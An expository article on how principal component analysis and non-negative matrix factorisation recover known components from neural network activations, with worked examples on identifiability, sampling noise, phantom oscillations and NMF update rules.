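# Recovering known components of neural activations with PCA and NMF

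## Activations, components and ground truth

Principal component analysis (PCA) and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) summarise a large table of numbers with a small number of patterns. PCA dates from the early twentieth century, and the usual reference for NMF is a 1999 paper by Lee and Seung. Both are used in interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out what goes on inside a neural network. In this work, the table holds the network's internal signals, and researchers hope that the patterns correspond to variables the network computes with, such as the threats in a chess position or the tone of a sentence. As early as 1991, Elman applied PCA to the internal states of a small recurrent network to follow how they moved as the network processed a sentence word by word (described in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

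For some systems, researchers already know the variables underlying the signals. They can test PCA or NMF by applying it to those signals and counting how many of the known variables it recovers.

### From a network to a matrix

A neural network consists of layers, and each layer consists of units, or neurons. A typical unit computes a weighted sum of numbers from the previous layer and applies a simple nonlinear function. The result is one number, the unit's activation for the given input. The activations of all d units in a layer form a vector, which is a point in a d-dimensional space called the layer's latent space.

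Running n inputs through the network and stacking the resulting vectors as rows gives the data matrix X, with n rows and d columns. Each row holds the layer's output for one input, and each column holds one neuron's output across all the inputs. These matrices can be large. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, studied DeepMind's AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Each block of its network outputs 256 numbers for every square of the board, so d is 16,384. With the 100,000 positions that the team used to fit many of its tests, X has about 1.6 billion entries.

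To factorise X is to write it as

X = AD + E

where D has k rows and d columns, A has n rows and k columns, and E is whatever is left over. Each row of D is a direction in the latent space. Each entry of A is a coefficient that gives the strength of one direction in one sample. Written out for a single sample, the equation reads

row i of X = A(i,1)·d1 + A(i,2)·d2 + … + A(i,k)·dk + row i of E

A component is a direction together with its column of coefficients. The analyst chooses the rank, k, which is usually far smaller than d. For the AlphaZero matrix, a rank of 50 would replace 1.6 billion numbers with fewer than 6 million.

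The standard way to choose A and D is to minimize the sum of the squared entries of E. This doesn't determine A and D uniquely, because replacing A by AM and D by M⁻¹D, for any invertible k-by-k matrix M, changes the directions but leaves the product AD the same. So every method has to add a constraint. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024) lists the common ones. PCA requires the directions to be perpendicular and of length one. NMF forbids negative entries in both A and D. K-means clustering lets each sample use exactly one direction. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions, lets only a few of them be active at once. According to *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023), each sample uses nearly all of the components under PCA, one under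 k-means, and something in between under NMF.

Each of these constraints is a guess about how the network arranges its variables. If the guess is wrong, the method still returns k directions, and they may still reconstruct X very well. Even if the guess is right, several answers may fit both the data and the constraint. The components are called identifiable when only one answer fits, up to their order and scale.

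### Why researchers factorise at all

Reading X one column at a time to see what each neuron responds to would be simpler, but it only works sometimes. Barez and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is strongly active on the word "blue", stays near zero otherwise, and shifts the output towards or away from blue things when a researcher changes its value. But many neurons respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts, which researchers call polysemanticity. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a layer represents more components than it has dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a network can also have polysemantic neurons when its directions are perpendicular and it has plenty of room for them, because the directions do not line up with the neuron axes.

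Distributed codes give another, more general reason to expect mixing. *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) compares a code that reserves one unit for each kind of input with a distributed code, in which the pattern across many units carries the information. Ten on/off features can distinguish 1,024 kinds of input, which would take 1,024 units in a code with one unit per kind. Each unit in a distributed code carries only part of the information, so it makes sense to look for directions that combine several units.

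The other alternative is a probe, a small model (usually linear) that a researcher trains to predict a labelled property from the activations. McGrath and colleagues took many of their chess concepts from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and programmed 116 more, including forks, pins and features of pawn structure. Their probes predicted many of these concepts well. Probes ten or more layers into the network explained more than 75% of the variance in Stockfish's overall score once the network had trained for long enough.

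A probe cannot find a concept that nobody has labelled. McGrath and colleagues defined a concept as a function of the board that somebody has specified beforehand, and later used NMF because its output is "not tied to pre-existing human concepts". Barez and colleagues similarly write that methods that use labels often do better on the concepts they target but discover nothing new. A factorisation needs no labels, but its directions are unnamed, so somebody has to look at the samples with the largest coefficients and decide what they have in common.

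### Why a plausible component is weak evidence

People are good at finding something in common among examples, so they can see meaning in components that have none. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. The paper describes a similar experiment on BERT, a language model, with random weights, so it had learned nothing. The experimenters ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through the model, averaged the activations over each sentence, computed principal components at every layer, and correlated each component with the label "positive" or "negative". Some components passed the conventional significance threshold of p < 0.05.

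Chance easily explains that result, because about one test in twenty passes by luck at a threshold of 0.05, and the experimenters deliberately did not correct for multiple tests. A follow-up experiment in the same paper is harder to dismiss. Linear probes for sentiment on the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer. But when the experimenters repeated the procedure on 100 randomly reinitialised copies of BERT, no layer of the trained model was statistically distinguishable from the copies. A random network scrambles its input but preserves much of the information in it, so a component can track sentiment even in a network that has never computed anything about sentiment.

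In a related check, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*) trained SAEs on a real language model while holding part of each SAE at, or close to, its random starting values. On an automated test of how interpretable the resulting units are, these constrained SAEs scored 0.87 and fully trained ones scored 0.90. Shi and colleagues fairly point out that the rest of each constrained SAE was still trained, so the result limits what a high score proves about the directions but does not show that the directions are worthless. People judge PCA and NMF components in much the same way, by asking whether a component seems to mean something, and it would be surprising if that judgement were more reliable for these methods.

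### Three kinds of ground truth

We can test a method by checking whether it recovers known components, meaning components that were established independently of that method. The strength of the test depends on how the components were established. Researchers use three sources of known components, which range from strong to weak.

The strongest ground truth comes from synthetic data with planted directions. The researcher invents the components, generates activations from them, and gives the method only the activations. The researcher can then check the returned directions against the true D and the returned coefficients against the true A. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions. In one version of their data, each direction had a probability of 0.00625 of being present in a sample, for an average of 20 per sample, and each present direction got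 a random positive strength. Results on such data may not carry over to real networks. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) try to narrow this gap in *SynthSAEBench* with components that are correlated and arranged in hierarchies, and in the benchmark that Shi and colleagues describe, 16,384 directions share 768 dimensions. But the generator still builds every sample as a sum of directions, and whether a trained network does the same is part of what researchers want to find out, so a failure on planted data is probably more informative than a success.

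The next kind of ground truth is variables known from a system's design. The designers of a microprocessor know what each of its registers does, so a researcher can simulate the chip, record its signals, and test whether PCA or NMF recovers the registers. These variables are real in a strong sense because the machine uses them to operate.

Networks trained on board games nearly meet this standard. The rules of chess fix the position after every move, so the true values are available for every sample. But training, not a designer, determined whether the network tracks the position and along which directions. Shi and colleagues summarise a 2024 study by Karvonen and colleagues of a transformer (the architecture behind current language models) that learned from transcripts of chess games. Linear probes read the basic properties of the board almost perfectly, with a score of 0.98 out of 1, but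 fell below 0.95 on 6 of 15 concepts of chess strategy. If a factorisation misses one of those six, the reason may be that the network never represented the concept well. A score can also overstate what a method recovers. In the same study, SAEs at the first layer seemed to reconstruct the board with a score of 0.52, but this dropped to 0.01 when the researchers left out pieces still on their starting squares, which anyone could guess.

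Human labels are the weakest of the three. A person marks a sentence as positive or an image as containing a dog, or writes a formula for king safety. The label describes the input, and the network may have no variable that matches it. McGrath and colleagues found chess concepts, many of them involving pawns, that their probes could barely predict from any layer. A match can also mislead. Karvonen and colleagues' probes scored 0.89 on castling rights even in a randomly initialised model, because those rights correlate with the move number and the syntax of the transcript. No list of labels is complete, so we can't tell from the labels whether a factor that matches none of them is junk or a real variable that nobody listed.

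### A running example

A miniature case with planted directions is small enough to work through by hand. Two neurons carry two components, with directions d1 = (2,1) and d2 = (1,2). Each component is present with probability one half, independently of the other, and always at strength 1. There are four equally likely samples:

| d1 present | d2 present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | 0 |
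| yes | no | 2 | 1 |
| no | yes | 1 | 2 |
| yes | yes | 3 | 3 |

The two right-hand columns are X. The two left-hand columns are the true A, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The rows of the true D are (2,1) and (1,2). E is zero because there is no noise.

This small example has some of the features that make real activations hard to analyze. Both neurons respond to both components, so neither neuron can serve as a label for either component. The two directions are also not perpendicular, with an angle of about 37 degrees between them (cosine 0.8). The example does not involve superposition, because it has exactly as many components as neurons.

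The analyst sees only the neuron columns and has to recover the directions (2,1) and (1,2) from them. A good fit is not enough to identify these directions, because the true components are not the only ones that fit the data perfectly. Using the neurons themselves as components, with directions (1,0) and (0,1) and X as the table of coefficients, also reconstructs all four samples exactly.

### Three different remainders

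When someone reports that a factorisation "captured 70%" of what a layer represents, the remaining 30% could be any of three quantities, which people often confuse.

Unexplained variance measures how much of the activations X the reconstruction AD fails to capture. It is the squared error of the reconstruction divided by the squared error of always guessing the average activation. Explained variance is one minus this ratio. Computing either requires only X and AD, not the ground truth.

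Measuring recovery requires a list of known components and a rule for when a returned component matches one of them. The recovery share is the fraction of known components that have a match, and the rest count as not found. In the running example, the neuron directions explain all the variance but match neither known component under a rule that requires exact agreement.

The gap between variance explained and components recovered also appears on a larger scale. Korznikov and colleagues compared four SAE designs on a version of their synthetic data where some components are far more common than others. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but one recovered 43% of the planted directions and the other three recovered between 7 and 9%.

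One remainder is the fraction of the k returned factors that nobody can interpret. It depends on who examines the factors, for how long, and with what tools. It can be high even when the other two remainders are zero, for example if a method returns exactly the variables a network uses but people have no words for them.

Shi and colleagues found similar confusion in the literature on SAEs and related methods, where "dark matter" refers to several kinds of unexplained remainder. In a 2024 report on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, it means unexplained activation variance, which was at most 35% of the total. In a 2025 report on an 18-layer model, it means the 39% of influence, traced along weighted paths through the network, that passed through the error terms. In a report on Claude 3.5 Haiku, it means the prompts for which the researchers did not get an explanation they found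 satisfying, roughly three quarters of those they tried. These percentages have different denominators, so we can't compare 35% with 39% to tell which model its researchers understood better.

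## How PCA finds directions, and when they are the true ones

Many pairs A and D give the same product AD. PCA selects one pair by taking perpendicular directions in order of variance. The first is the direction along which the activations vary most, the second captures as much of the remaining variance as possible, and so on up to k directions. Ghojogh and Crowley (2019), in *Unsupervised and Supervised Principal Component Analysis*, trace the method to a 1901 paper by Pearson.

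There is no obvious reason for a network to arrange its variables this way. But the algebra is simple enough that we can work out exactly when PCA finds the true directions, and what it returns otherwise.

### From activations to directions

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Centre the data. Subtract each neuron's average from its column of X, and call the result Xc.
2. Compute the covariance matrix C = XcᵀXc / n, which has d rows and d columns. Its diagonal holds the variance of each neuron. The entry in row i and column j measures how far neurons i and j rise and fall together.
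3. Find the eigenvectors of C. These are the directions that C stretches or shrinks without turning, and the stretching factor is the eigenvalue.
4. Keep the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, scaled to length one, as the rows of D. The coefficients are then A = XcDᵀ.

Adding the averages back to AD gives the reconstruction of X.

The variance of the data along a unit vector u is uᵀCu, where C is the covariance matrix. Ghojogh and Crowley maximise this quantity with a Lagrange multiplier λ that holds the length of u at one, and setting the derivative to zero gives Cu = λu. The solution must therefore be an eigenvector of C. The variance along an eigenvector is its eigenvalue, so the direction of greatest variance is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. Eigenvectors of C with different eigenvalues are perpendicular, so the eigenvector with the next largest eigenvalue is the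 next principal component. Dividing an eigenvalue by the sum of all the eigenvalues gives the share of variance that its component explains.

Centring matters because without it, the first direction tends to point from the origin towards the average activation, so it mostly reflects where the samples lie rather than how they differ. Ghojogh and Crowley mention that people who work with text sometimes skip centring anyway, because it makes some word counts negative. Uncentred PCA is called latent semantic analysis.

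Software can also skip the covariance matrix, which for the AlphaZero layer would have 268 million entries. The singular value decomposition writes the centred data as

Xc = USVᵀ

where the columns of U are perpendicular and of length one, as are the columns of V, and S is a diagonal matrix of non-negative numbers called singular values. Substituting this into the definition of C gives C = VS²Vᵀ / n. The columns of V are therefore the eigenvectors of C, and each eigenvalue is a squared singular value divided by n. The first k columns of V supply the rows of D, and the first k columns of U, multiplied by their singular values, supply A.

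Eckart and Young proved that cutting off the decomposition after k terms gives the rank-k matrix with the smallest squared error, so no other linear method that uses k directions, including NMF, can reconstruct the activations more accurately. This guarantee is PCA's main advantage, but it covers only reconstruction.

### The running example

In the miniature case, where d1 = (2,1) and d2 = (1,2), both neurons average 1.5. After centring, each neuron has a variance of 5/4 and the covariance between them is 1, so

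C = ¼ [[5, 4], [4, 5]]

The eigenvectors lie along (1,1) and (1,−1), with eigenvalues 9/4 and 1/4. The first component explains 90% of the variance and the second explains the other 10%.

| Components present | Neurons | First coefficient | Second coefficient | Reconstruction from the first component alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | (0, 0) | −2.12 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| d1 only | (2, 1) | 0 | 0.71 | (1.5, 1.5) |
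| d2 only | (1, 2) | 0 | −0.71 | (1.5, 1.5) |
| both | (3, 3) | 2.12 | 0 | (3, 3) |

The first coefficient depends only on how many components are present, so it is the same for a sample with only d1 and a sample with only d2. The second coefficient differs between these two samples, but it is zero both when neither component is present and when both are. Neither coefficient alone is enough to determine whether d1 is present.

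An analyst could easily miss this. The first direction has a cosine of 0.949 with both d1 and d2, so a lenient scoring rule might accept it as a match for d1. The samples with the largest first coefficient would all contain both d1 and d2. The analyst would naturally conclude that the network has a single variable for "both things at once", and that the leftover 10% of the variance is hardly worth naming.

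More data would not help, because the four samples already give the exact covariance and there is no noise.

PCA always returns uncorrelated coefficients, but the two in the table are not independent, which is a sign that something is wrong, because the true coefficients are. Whenever one PCA coefficient is far from zero, the other is exactly zero, so the correlation between their squares is −1. Ridgeway (2016), in *A Survey of Inductive Biases for Factorial Representation-Learning*, explains that removing correlation is enough to produce independent factors when the factors follow a joint Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, because such variables have no dependence beyond correlation. On/off variables do not follow that distribution. Independent component analysis, a relative of PCA, uses the dependence that remains after correlation is removed.

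### When the axes are the true ones

Suppose the activations really are a sum of components, with directions d1, d2, …, dk and uncorrelated coefficients whose variances are v1, v2, …, vk. Writing each direction as a column, the covariance matrix is

C = v1·d1d1ᵀ + v2·d2d2ᵀ + … + vk·dkdkᵀ

In the running example both variances are ¼, and the sum gives the matrix above. Multiplying one of the true directions, say d1, by C gives a sum of all the true directions, each multiplied by its variance and by its dot product with d1. If the true directions are all perpendicular, every dot product is zero except that of d1 with itself, so the sum reduces to d1 multiplied by v1 and by the squared length of d1. So d1 is an eigenvector of C, and the same holds for all the other true directions.

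That gives two of the conditions: perpendicular directions and uncorrelated coefficients. The third is that the eigenvalues must all differ, since otherwise other directions are eigenvectors too. When all three hold, PCA returns the true directions up to sign and scale. (Flipping the sign of a direction and of its coefficients changes nothing in AD.)

The running example breaks the first condition. Breaking the second does similar damage, even if the directions are perpendicular. Take two perpendicular directions of length one whose coefficients have variances v1 and v2 and covariance c. PCA's axes then differ from the true ones by an angle θ, where

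tan 2θ = 2c / (v1 − v2)

With variances of 4 and 1 and a correlation of 0.3, the angle is about 11 degrees, which most people would tolerate. With equal variances, it is 45 degrees for any nonzero correlation. Correlated variables are common. In chess, for example, a material advantage tends to go with a better position, so the first principal component could mix the two even if a network stored them along perpendicular directions.

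PCA also uses only the covariance matrix, so it finds the same components in any two datasets with the same covariance matrix. Dyer and Kording (2023) illustrate this in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* with three sets of points in the plane that have the same principal components. One is a Gaussian cloud, which PCA describes completely. Another is made up of several Gaussian clouds, for which perpendicular axes are the wrong description. The third is a single line of points in the shape of a dinosaur.

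### Recovering a subspace without its axes

When several eigenvalues are equal, PCA cannot determine which of the corresponding axes to choose. Suppose d1 and d2 are perpendicular and the data vary equally along both. The data then have the same variance in every direction in the plane they span, and every such direction is an eigenvector. Software will still return two vectors, but which two depends on rounding and the details of the algorithm.

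*Sparse PCA* (2012) states that when leading eigenvalues are tied, the individual eigenvectors can be unidentifiable, but the subspace they span is still unique. This requires that the cut-off not fall in the middle of a tie. A researcher can therefore recover exactly the right k-dimensional subspace, with every known component inside it, without recovering any of the right directions.

Exact ties are rare in real data, but near ties cause the same trouble in finite samples. Take two perpendicular, uncorrelated components with variances of 1.05 and 1. In a sample of 1,000 activations, their coefficients will typically show a chance correlation of about 0.03, which by the formula above turns the axes by 26 degrees. With 100,000 activations, the typical error falls to about 4 degrees. Climate scientists know this problem from applying PCA to weather maps, where patterns with similar variance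 often swap places from one dataset to the next. A simple check is to split the samples in half, run PCA on each half and compare the directions. This detects instability but not bias. In the running example, PCA on any large half would return the same wrong direction, (1,1).

Ridgeway makes the stronger claim that PCA's representations are unique only up to rotation, so one solution can be exchanged for other equally valid ones. Taken literally, this is too strong for PCA as defined above, because ranking the directions by variance fixes the axes when the variances differ. The claim does hold for the reconstruction, which stays the same however the k directions are rotated within their subspace, so only the convention of ranking by variance distinguishes PCA's axes from other rotations of them.

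The same holds for autoencoders, which are networks trained to reproduce their input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues, 2026) restates the classical result that a linear autoencoder with one middle unit, trained to minimize squared error, aligns with the leading eigenvector. With k middle units, training on squared error alone determines the subspace but not the axes within it.

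In interpretability work, claims about the subspace that several components span are often safer than claims about a single component. Near ties in variance among the first ten components of a layer don't affect a claim that the ten together contain the information needed for some task, but they might undermine a claim that component 4 represents king safety.

### How much noise PCA can tolerate

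So far the covariance matrix has been exact. In practice researchers estimate it from a limited number of samples, and the rest of the layer's activity acts as noise. The usual model for studying this has a single true direction, called a spike. Each sample is

x = √s·a·v + z

where v is the spike direction (of length one), a is a random coefficient with variance 1, and z is noise with variance 1 in every one of the d directions. *No Statistical-Computational Gap in Spiked Matrix Models with Generative Network Priors* uses a version of this model and notes that researchers introduced it to study PCA itself. The true variance is 1 + s along v and 1 along everything perpendicular to v. With unlimited data, PCA would find v for any positive s.

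With limited data, some directions appear to have more variance than others by chance, even in pure noise. The size of this effect depends on the ratio g = d/n, the number of neurons divided by the number of samples. If every true variance is 1 and g = 0.25, the largest eigenvalue of the estimated covariance approaches (1 + √g)² = 2.25 as d and n grow with g fixed.

Baik, Ben Arous and Péché showed in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices* that a spike must exceed a sharp threshold to stand out from this. When the noise variance is 1, the largest sample eigenvalue separates from the others only if some true variance exceeds 1 + √g, which means s > √g in the notation here. Their theorem covers Gaussian data with complex-number entries. Bloemendal and Virág (2010), in *Limits of spiked random matrices I*, later worked out how the largest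 eigenvalue behaves near the threshold for real numbers, proving a conjecture from the earlier paper.

Clearing the threshold does not make the direction accurate. *A Guide for Sparse PCA* gives a formula that it credits to Johnstone and Lu for the squared cosine between the estimated direction and the true one. Above the threshold, as n and d grow together, it approaches

cos² = (1 − g/s²) / (1 + g/s)

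and below the threshold it approaches zero. Take four samples per neuron, so g = 0.25, and a spike with s = 1, which doubles the variance along v. The threshold is √0.25 = 0.5, so the spike clears it comfortably. The squared cosine is (1 − 0.25) / (1 + 0.25) = 0.6. That corresponds to an angle of about 39 degrees between the estimate and the truth, in a problem with one component and no other complications.

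The same formula gives squared cosines for other cases:

| Samples per neuron | s = 0.5 | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The AlphaZero matrix has about six samples per neuron. If its noise were of this simple kind, PCA would recover a direction with s = 1 with a squared cosine of 0.72, and would not recover a direction with s = 0.4 at all. These figures are rough, because the noise in a real layer varies from direction to direction and positions from the same game resemble each other. Both complications probably make recovery worse. More samples per neuron would improve it, and an experimenter can usually get them with little extra compute by running more inputs through the network.

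Johnstone and Lu concluded more generally in *Sparse Principal Components Analysis* (2009) that the estimated leading direction converges to the true one only if the number of variables becomes negligible compared with the number of samples. If the ratio of variables to samples stays fixed, an error remains however large the dataset grows. They used this to argue for selecting a subset of the variables before running PCA, which helps if the signal is concentrated in a few of them. Applying this method to activations would mean assuming that a component involves only a few neurons, and distributed codes are a reason to doubt that.

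### A variable that leaves no trace in the covariance

PCA would also miss some components with any amount of data. Conde Mendes and colleagues built a model in which this happens and solved it mathematically. Each sample contains two planted directions, u and v, with coefficients a and b, plus noise. The two coefficients depend on each other but are uncorrelated. For example, drawing a from a standard bell curve and setting b = a² − 1 fits the model's assumptions. Here a determines b exactly, but a and −a give the same b, so b does not tend to rise or fall as a rises, and the correlation is zero.

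The model also shrinks the data along v so that the total variance there, from b and the noise together, is exactly 1, the same as along a direction with only noise. The covariance matrix then equals that of pure noise plus a term for u, and does not depend on v. PCA therefore finds u if u is strong enough, but its estimate overlaps with v no more than chance.

Other statistics do involve v. Conde Mendes and colleagues define a correlation exponent, the smallest whole number p for which the average of aᵖb is not zero. If p = 1, the coefficients are correlated and PCA partly recovers both directions. If p is 2 or more, PCA misses v. In the example above, p = 2 because the average of a²b is 2. An iterative algorithm called approximate message passing partly recovers both directions for any finite p, with no more data than PCA needs to detect u alone. For p ≥ 2, its threshold is the one that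 Baik, Ben Arous and Péché found.

A nonlinear autoencoder with a single middle unit can also find v, depending on the unit's nonlinear function. With ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, it can find v when p = 2 but not when p = 3. With tanh, an S-shaped function, it can find v when p = 3 but not when p = 2. With a purely quadratic function, it fails in both cases.

The linear autoencoder, which amounts to PCA, reconstructs new data better than the nonlinear autoencoders, even though it misses half of the structure. Choosing between them by reconstruction error would therefore lead to the wrong model.

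How much this should worry people who study networks depends on the shrinking step. Without it, b would add variance along v, and PCA would find v as an ordinary spike once that variance exceeded the noise threshold. To stay hidden, a component must therefore have no excess variance as well as being uncorrelated with a. I know of no reason for a trained network to balance its variances so precisely, but a component with small excess variance falls below the threshold at realistic sample sizes, so the practical result is much the same.

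### Scale and outlier dimensions

PCA ranks directions by variance, so its results depend on the units of measurement. For example, if one length is recorded in millimetres and another in metres, PCA will rank the direction of the first highest. Neural activations have no standard units, but they can differ greatly in size between neurons, which can have the same effect.

If we add a third neuron to the running example and set it to −10 or 10 at random, regardless of whether d1 or d2 is present, its variance is 100. The other two neurons have a total variance of 2.5. The first principal component is now the third neuron, which explains 97.6% of the variance. The direction (1,1), which used to explain 90%, now explains 2.2%. An analyst who used the common rule of keeping enough components to explain 95% of the variance would keep only the first and lose all information about d1 and d2.

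Transformer language models often have a few coordinates with unusually large activations, called outlier dimensions. Their effect on PCA depends on how much they vary. Centring the data removes most of a nearly constant outlier, but without centring it dominates the first direction. An outlier that varies a lot dominates the first direction whether or not the data are centred. It may be doing something important in the network, but we can't tell that from its size alone.

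The usual way to keep high-variance neurons from dominating the components is to divide each neuron's activations by their standard deviation, which gives every neuron a variance of 1. This also amplifies neurons that carry mostly noise, and it changes the angles between directions. For example, the directions (1,1) and (1,−1) are perpendicular, but doubling the scale of the first neuron turns them into (2,1) and (2,−1), which are 53 degrees apart. A set of components can therefore satisfy PCA's conditions at one scale and violate them at another.

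When PCA is applied to two standardised neurons, it returns the directions (1,1) and (1,−1) whenever their correlation is not zero, whatever the true directions were. This happens because the covariance matrix has ones on the diagonal and the correlation in the other two places, and these are its eigenvectors. The effect is less extreme in larger layers, but the choice of scale is still an assumption about which differences between activations matter. A study that uses PCA ought to report that choice, and preferably the result under the alternative too.

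### Waves that are not in the data

In all the failures so far, PCA mixed or missed components that existed. It can also produce regular patterns that the data don't contain. The best understood case is the random walk, a path in which every step goes in a new random direction.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what happens when each row of X is one position along such a path and the space has many more dimensions than the path has steps. Random steps in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular to each other. The dot product between two positions on the path therefore depends only on how many steps they have in common, which is the number of steps taken by the earlier of the two. So the table of dot products between positions is nearly the same for every random walk, regardless of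 where the walk went. PCA's coefficients come from the eigenvectors of that table after centring, and these turn out to be waves. The coefficient of component j at step t is proportional to

cos(πjt/n)

The first component traces half a cosine wave over the length of the walk, the second a full wave, and the third one and a half. Plotting the second against the first gives a parabola, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1. Other pairs give looping figures called Lissajous curves. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated a walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions and found that it closely matched these predictions.

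The variances also look meaningful. Component j explains a share 6/(π²j²) of the variance, or 61% for the first, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. The walk has no turning point and no special direction, but a researcher who saw a smooth two-dimensional arc capturing three quarters of the variance might describe it as a low-dimensional process with a turning point in the middle.

Researchers had recorded a network's weights at many moments during training, applied PCA, and found that the first two components captured most of the variance. The same is true of a random walk. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein examined real training runs, including one of the image network ResNet-50-v2, and found that the variance was distributed across components much as it is in a random walk with a steady drift. These results are about weights, but the derivation only requires samples that wander gradually,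 and a network's activations could plausibly do so as the network processes a long text.

Smooth signals with small time shifts produce a related effect. *Demixed principal component analysis of population activity in higher cortical areas* (2014) explains it for recordings from brains. Suppose every neuron i follows the same signal z(t), with its own strength aᵢ, but with a small delay or advance τᵢ because the experimenters recorded the neurons in different sessions. Its activity is then

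aᵢz(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t)

where z′ is the rate of change of z. There is only one signal, but the right-hand side has two terms with different directions, so PCA returns a second component that follows z′. In the recordings discussed in the paper, which come from a working-memory task, the second and third components related to the animal's decision closely resembled the first and second derivatives of the leading one. The paper treats them as probable artefacts.

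When the shifts are large, PCA gives full sets of waves. Konstantin (2012), a blogger, made a list of 250 numbers out of 50 random levels and ran PCA on 1,000 randomly shifted copies of it. The components were sines and cosines, although the original list was random. When all shifts are equally likely, the covariance between two positions depends only on the distance between them, and waves are eigenvectors of any covariance matrix with this property. Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, derives a similar link between principal components and the Fourier transform for physical systems that look the same at every point of a grid. Images nearly have this property, and Dyer and Kording cite a 1992 study in which PCA on natural images gave wave-like components.

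Shinn named these patterns phantom oscillations in a 2023 paper. Dyer and Kording's commentary on the paper agrees with the warning and extends it to other methods. They suggest that dropping the requirement of perpendicular directions, or forbidding negative values as NMF does, can bring the components closer to the real sources. But a more flexible method also has more ways to produce a pattern. They point to jPCA, a variant designed to find rotations in brain activity. Other researchers showed that it found rotations in data that had none.

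### Telling real waves from phantom ones

Sometimes the waves PCA finds are real and show how a network works. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (Kitouni, Nolte et al., 2024) describes small networks that learn modular addition, which is arithmetic on a clock face. The vectors these networks assign to the numbers form a circle in the first two principal components, and the networks add two numbers by averaging their positions on it.

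One control is to generate artificial data that are as smooth as the real data but contain no shared signal, run PCA on them, and check whether the real components explain more variance or have a different shape. Another is to analyze the change from each sample to the next. In a pure random walk these changes are independent, so the waves disappear, whereas a real shared direction of movement should remain. Shuffling the samples does not work as a control because the covariance matrix does not depend on the order of the rows, so PCA returns the same directions.

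In their main study, Kitouni and colleagues trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei, such as the binding energy, from the numbers of protons and neutrons. The vectors for successive neutron numbers formed a helix in the first three principal components. Smoothness alone might have produced a curve, since neighbouring numbers have similar properties, but the team offered two pieces of evidence against that explanation.

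One test checked whether the network relies on the leading components. It kept only the first k components of the activations, set the others to zero, passed the result through the rest of the network and measured the error in the predicted binding energy. A fairly small number of components recovered most of the performance. This shows that the network uses the subspace, but not that the axes mean anything, because any rotation within the subspace would give the same reconstruction and therefore the same error. The test also doesn't rule out a phantom, since a network could make good use of vectors that only vary smoothly with the neutron number.

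The other was the shape of the components. They write that in phantom oscillations each component typically has its own frequency, and lower frequencies explain more variance. Their components had features that did not fit this pattern, including a split between even and odd proton numbers. The split is good evidence against phantom oscillations, because smoothness would make neighbouring proton numbers similar, and here they differ. The rule about frequencies is less reliable, because randomly shifted signals on a ring, like those in Konstantin's example, produce pairs of components with the same frequency.

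In their most convincing experiment, they fitted a helix to the vectors, changed its dimensions and observed the effect on the network's predictions. Stretching the helix along its axis shifted the predicted energies by a constant amount, much as changing the largest term in the standard formula for binding energy would. Increasing its radius sharpened the downward curves in the predictions. They fitted the helix to the part of the data that looked most like one, which leaves some room for biased selection. But if the pattern came only from the way PCA summarises smooth data, there would be no particular reason to expect that changing it would affect the predictions in such an orderly way.

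## How NMF finds parts, and when the answer is unique

In the running example, PCA's second direction was (1,−1), which puts a negative weight on one neuron. NMF allows no negative numbers in A or D, so it can't return that direction. For some datasets, this constraint leaves the true components as the only possible answer. For others, including the running example, it leaves infinitely many answers, and the one an analyst gets depends on the software's starting values.

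### The objective and the updates

NMF takes a matrix X with no negative entries and a rank k, and minimises

‖X − AD‖² with A ≥ 0 and D ≥ 0

where the double bars stand for the sum of the squared entries. The analyst does not centre the data, because subtracting the averages would make some entries negative.

PCA has an exact solution through eigenvectors. NMF has no such shortcut in general, so software starts from a guess and improves it. In 2000, Lee and Seung, in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, gave a popular way of doing this. It fills A and D with random positive numbers and then repeats two updates:

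D ← D × (AᵀX) / (AᵀAD)

A ← A × (XDᵀ) / (ADDᵀ)

The multiplication by the fraction and the division inside it work entry by entry. Everything on the right is non-negative, so no entry can become negative. If AD already equals X, every fraction is 1 and nothing changes.

In the running example, the sample (2,1) contains only d1, so its correct coefficients are 1 and 0 when D is held at the true directions. If the coefficients start at 1 and 1, the reconstruction is (3,3) and the squared error is 5. The first update multiplies the coefficients by the fractions 5/9 and 4/9, giving 0.56 and 0.44, and the error falls to 0.40. A second update gives 0.61 and 0.40. The second coefficient keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, because each update multiplies it by a positive number. After 100 updates it is still about 0.02.

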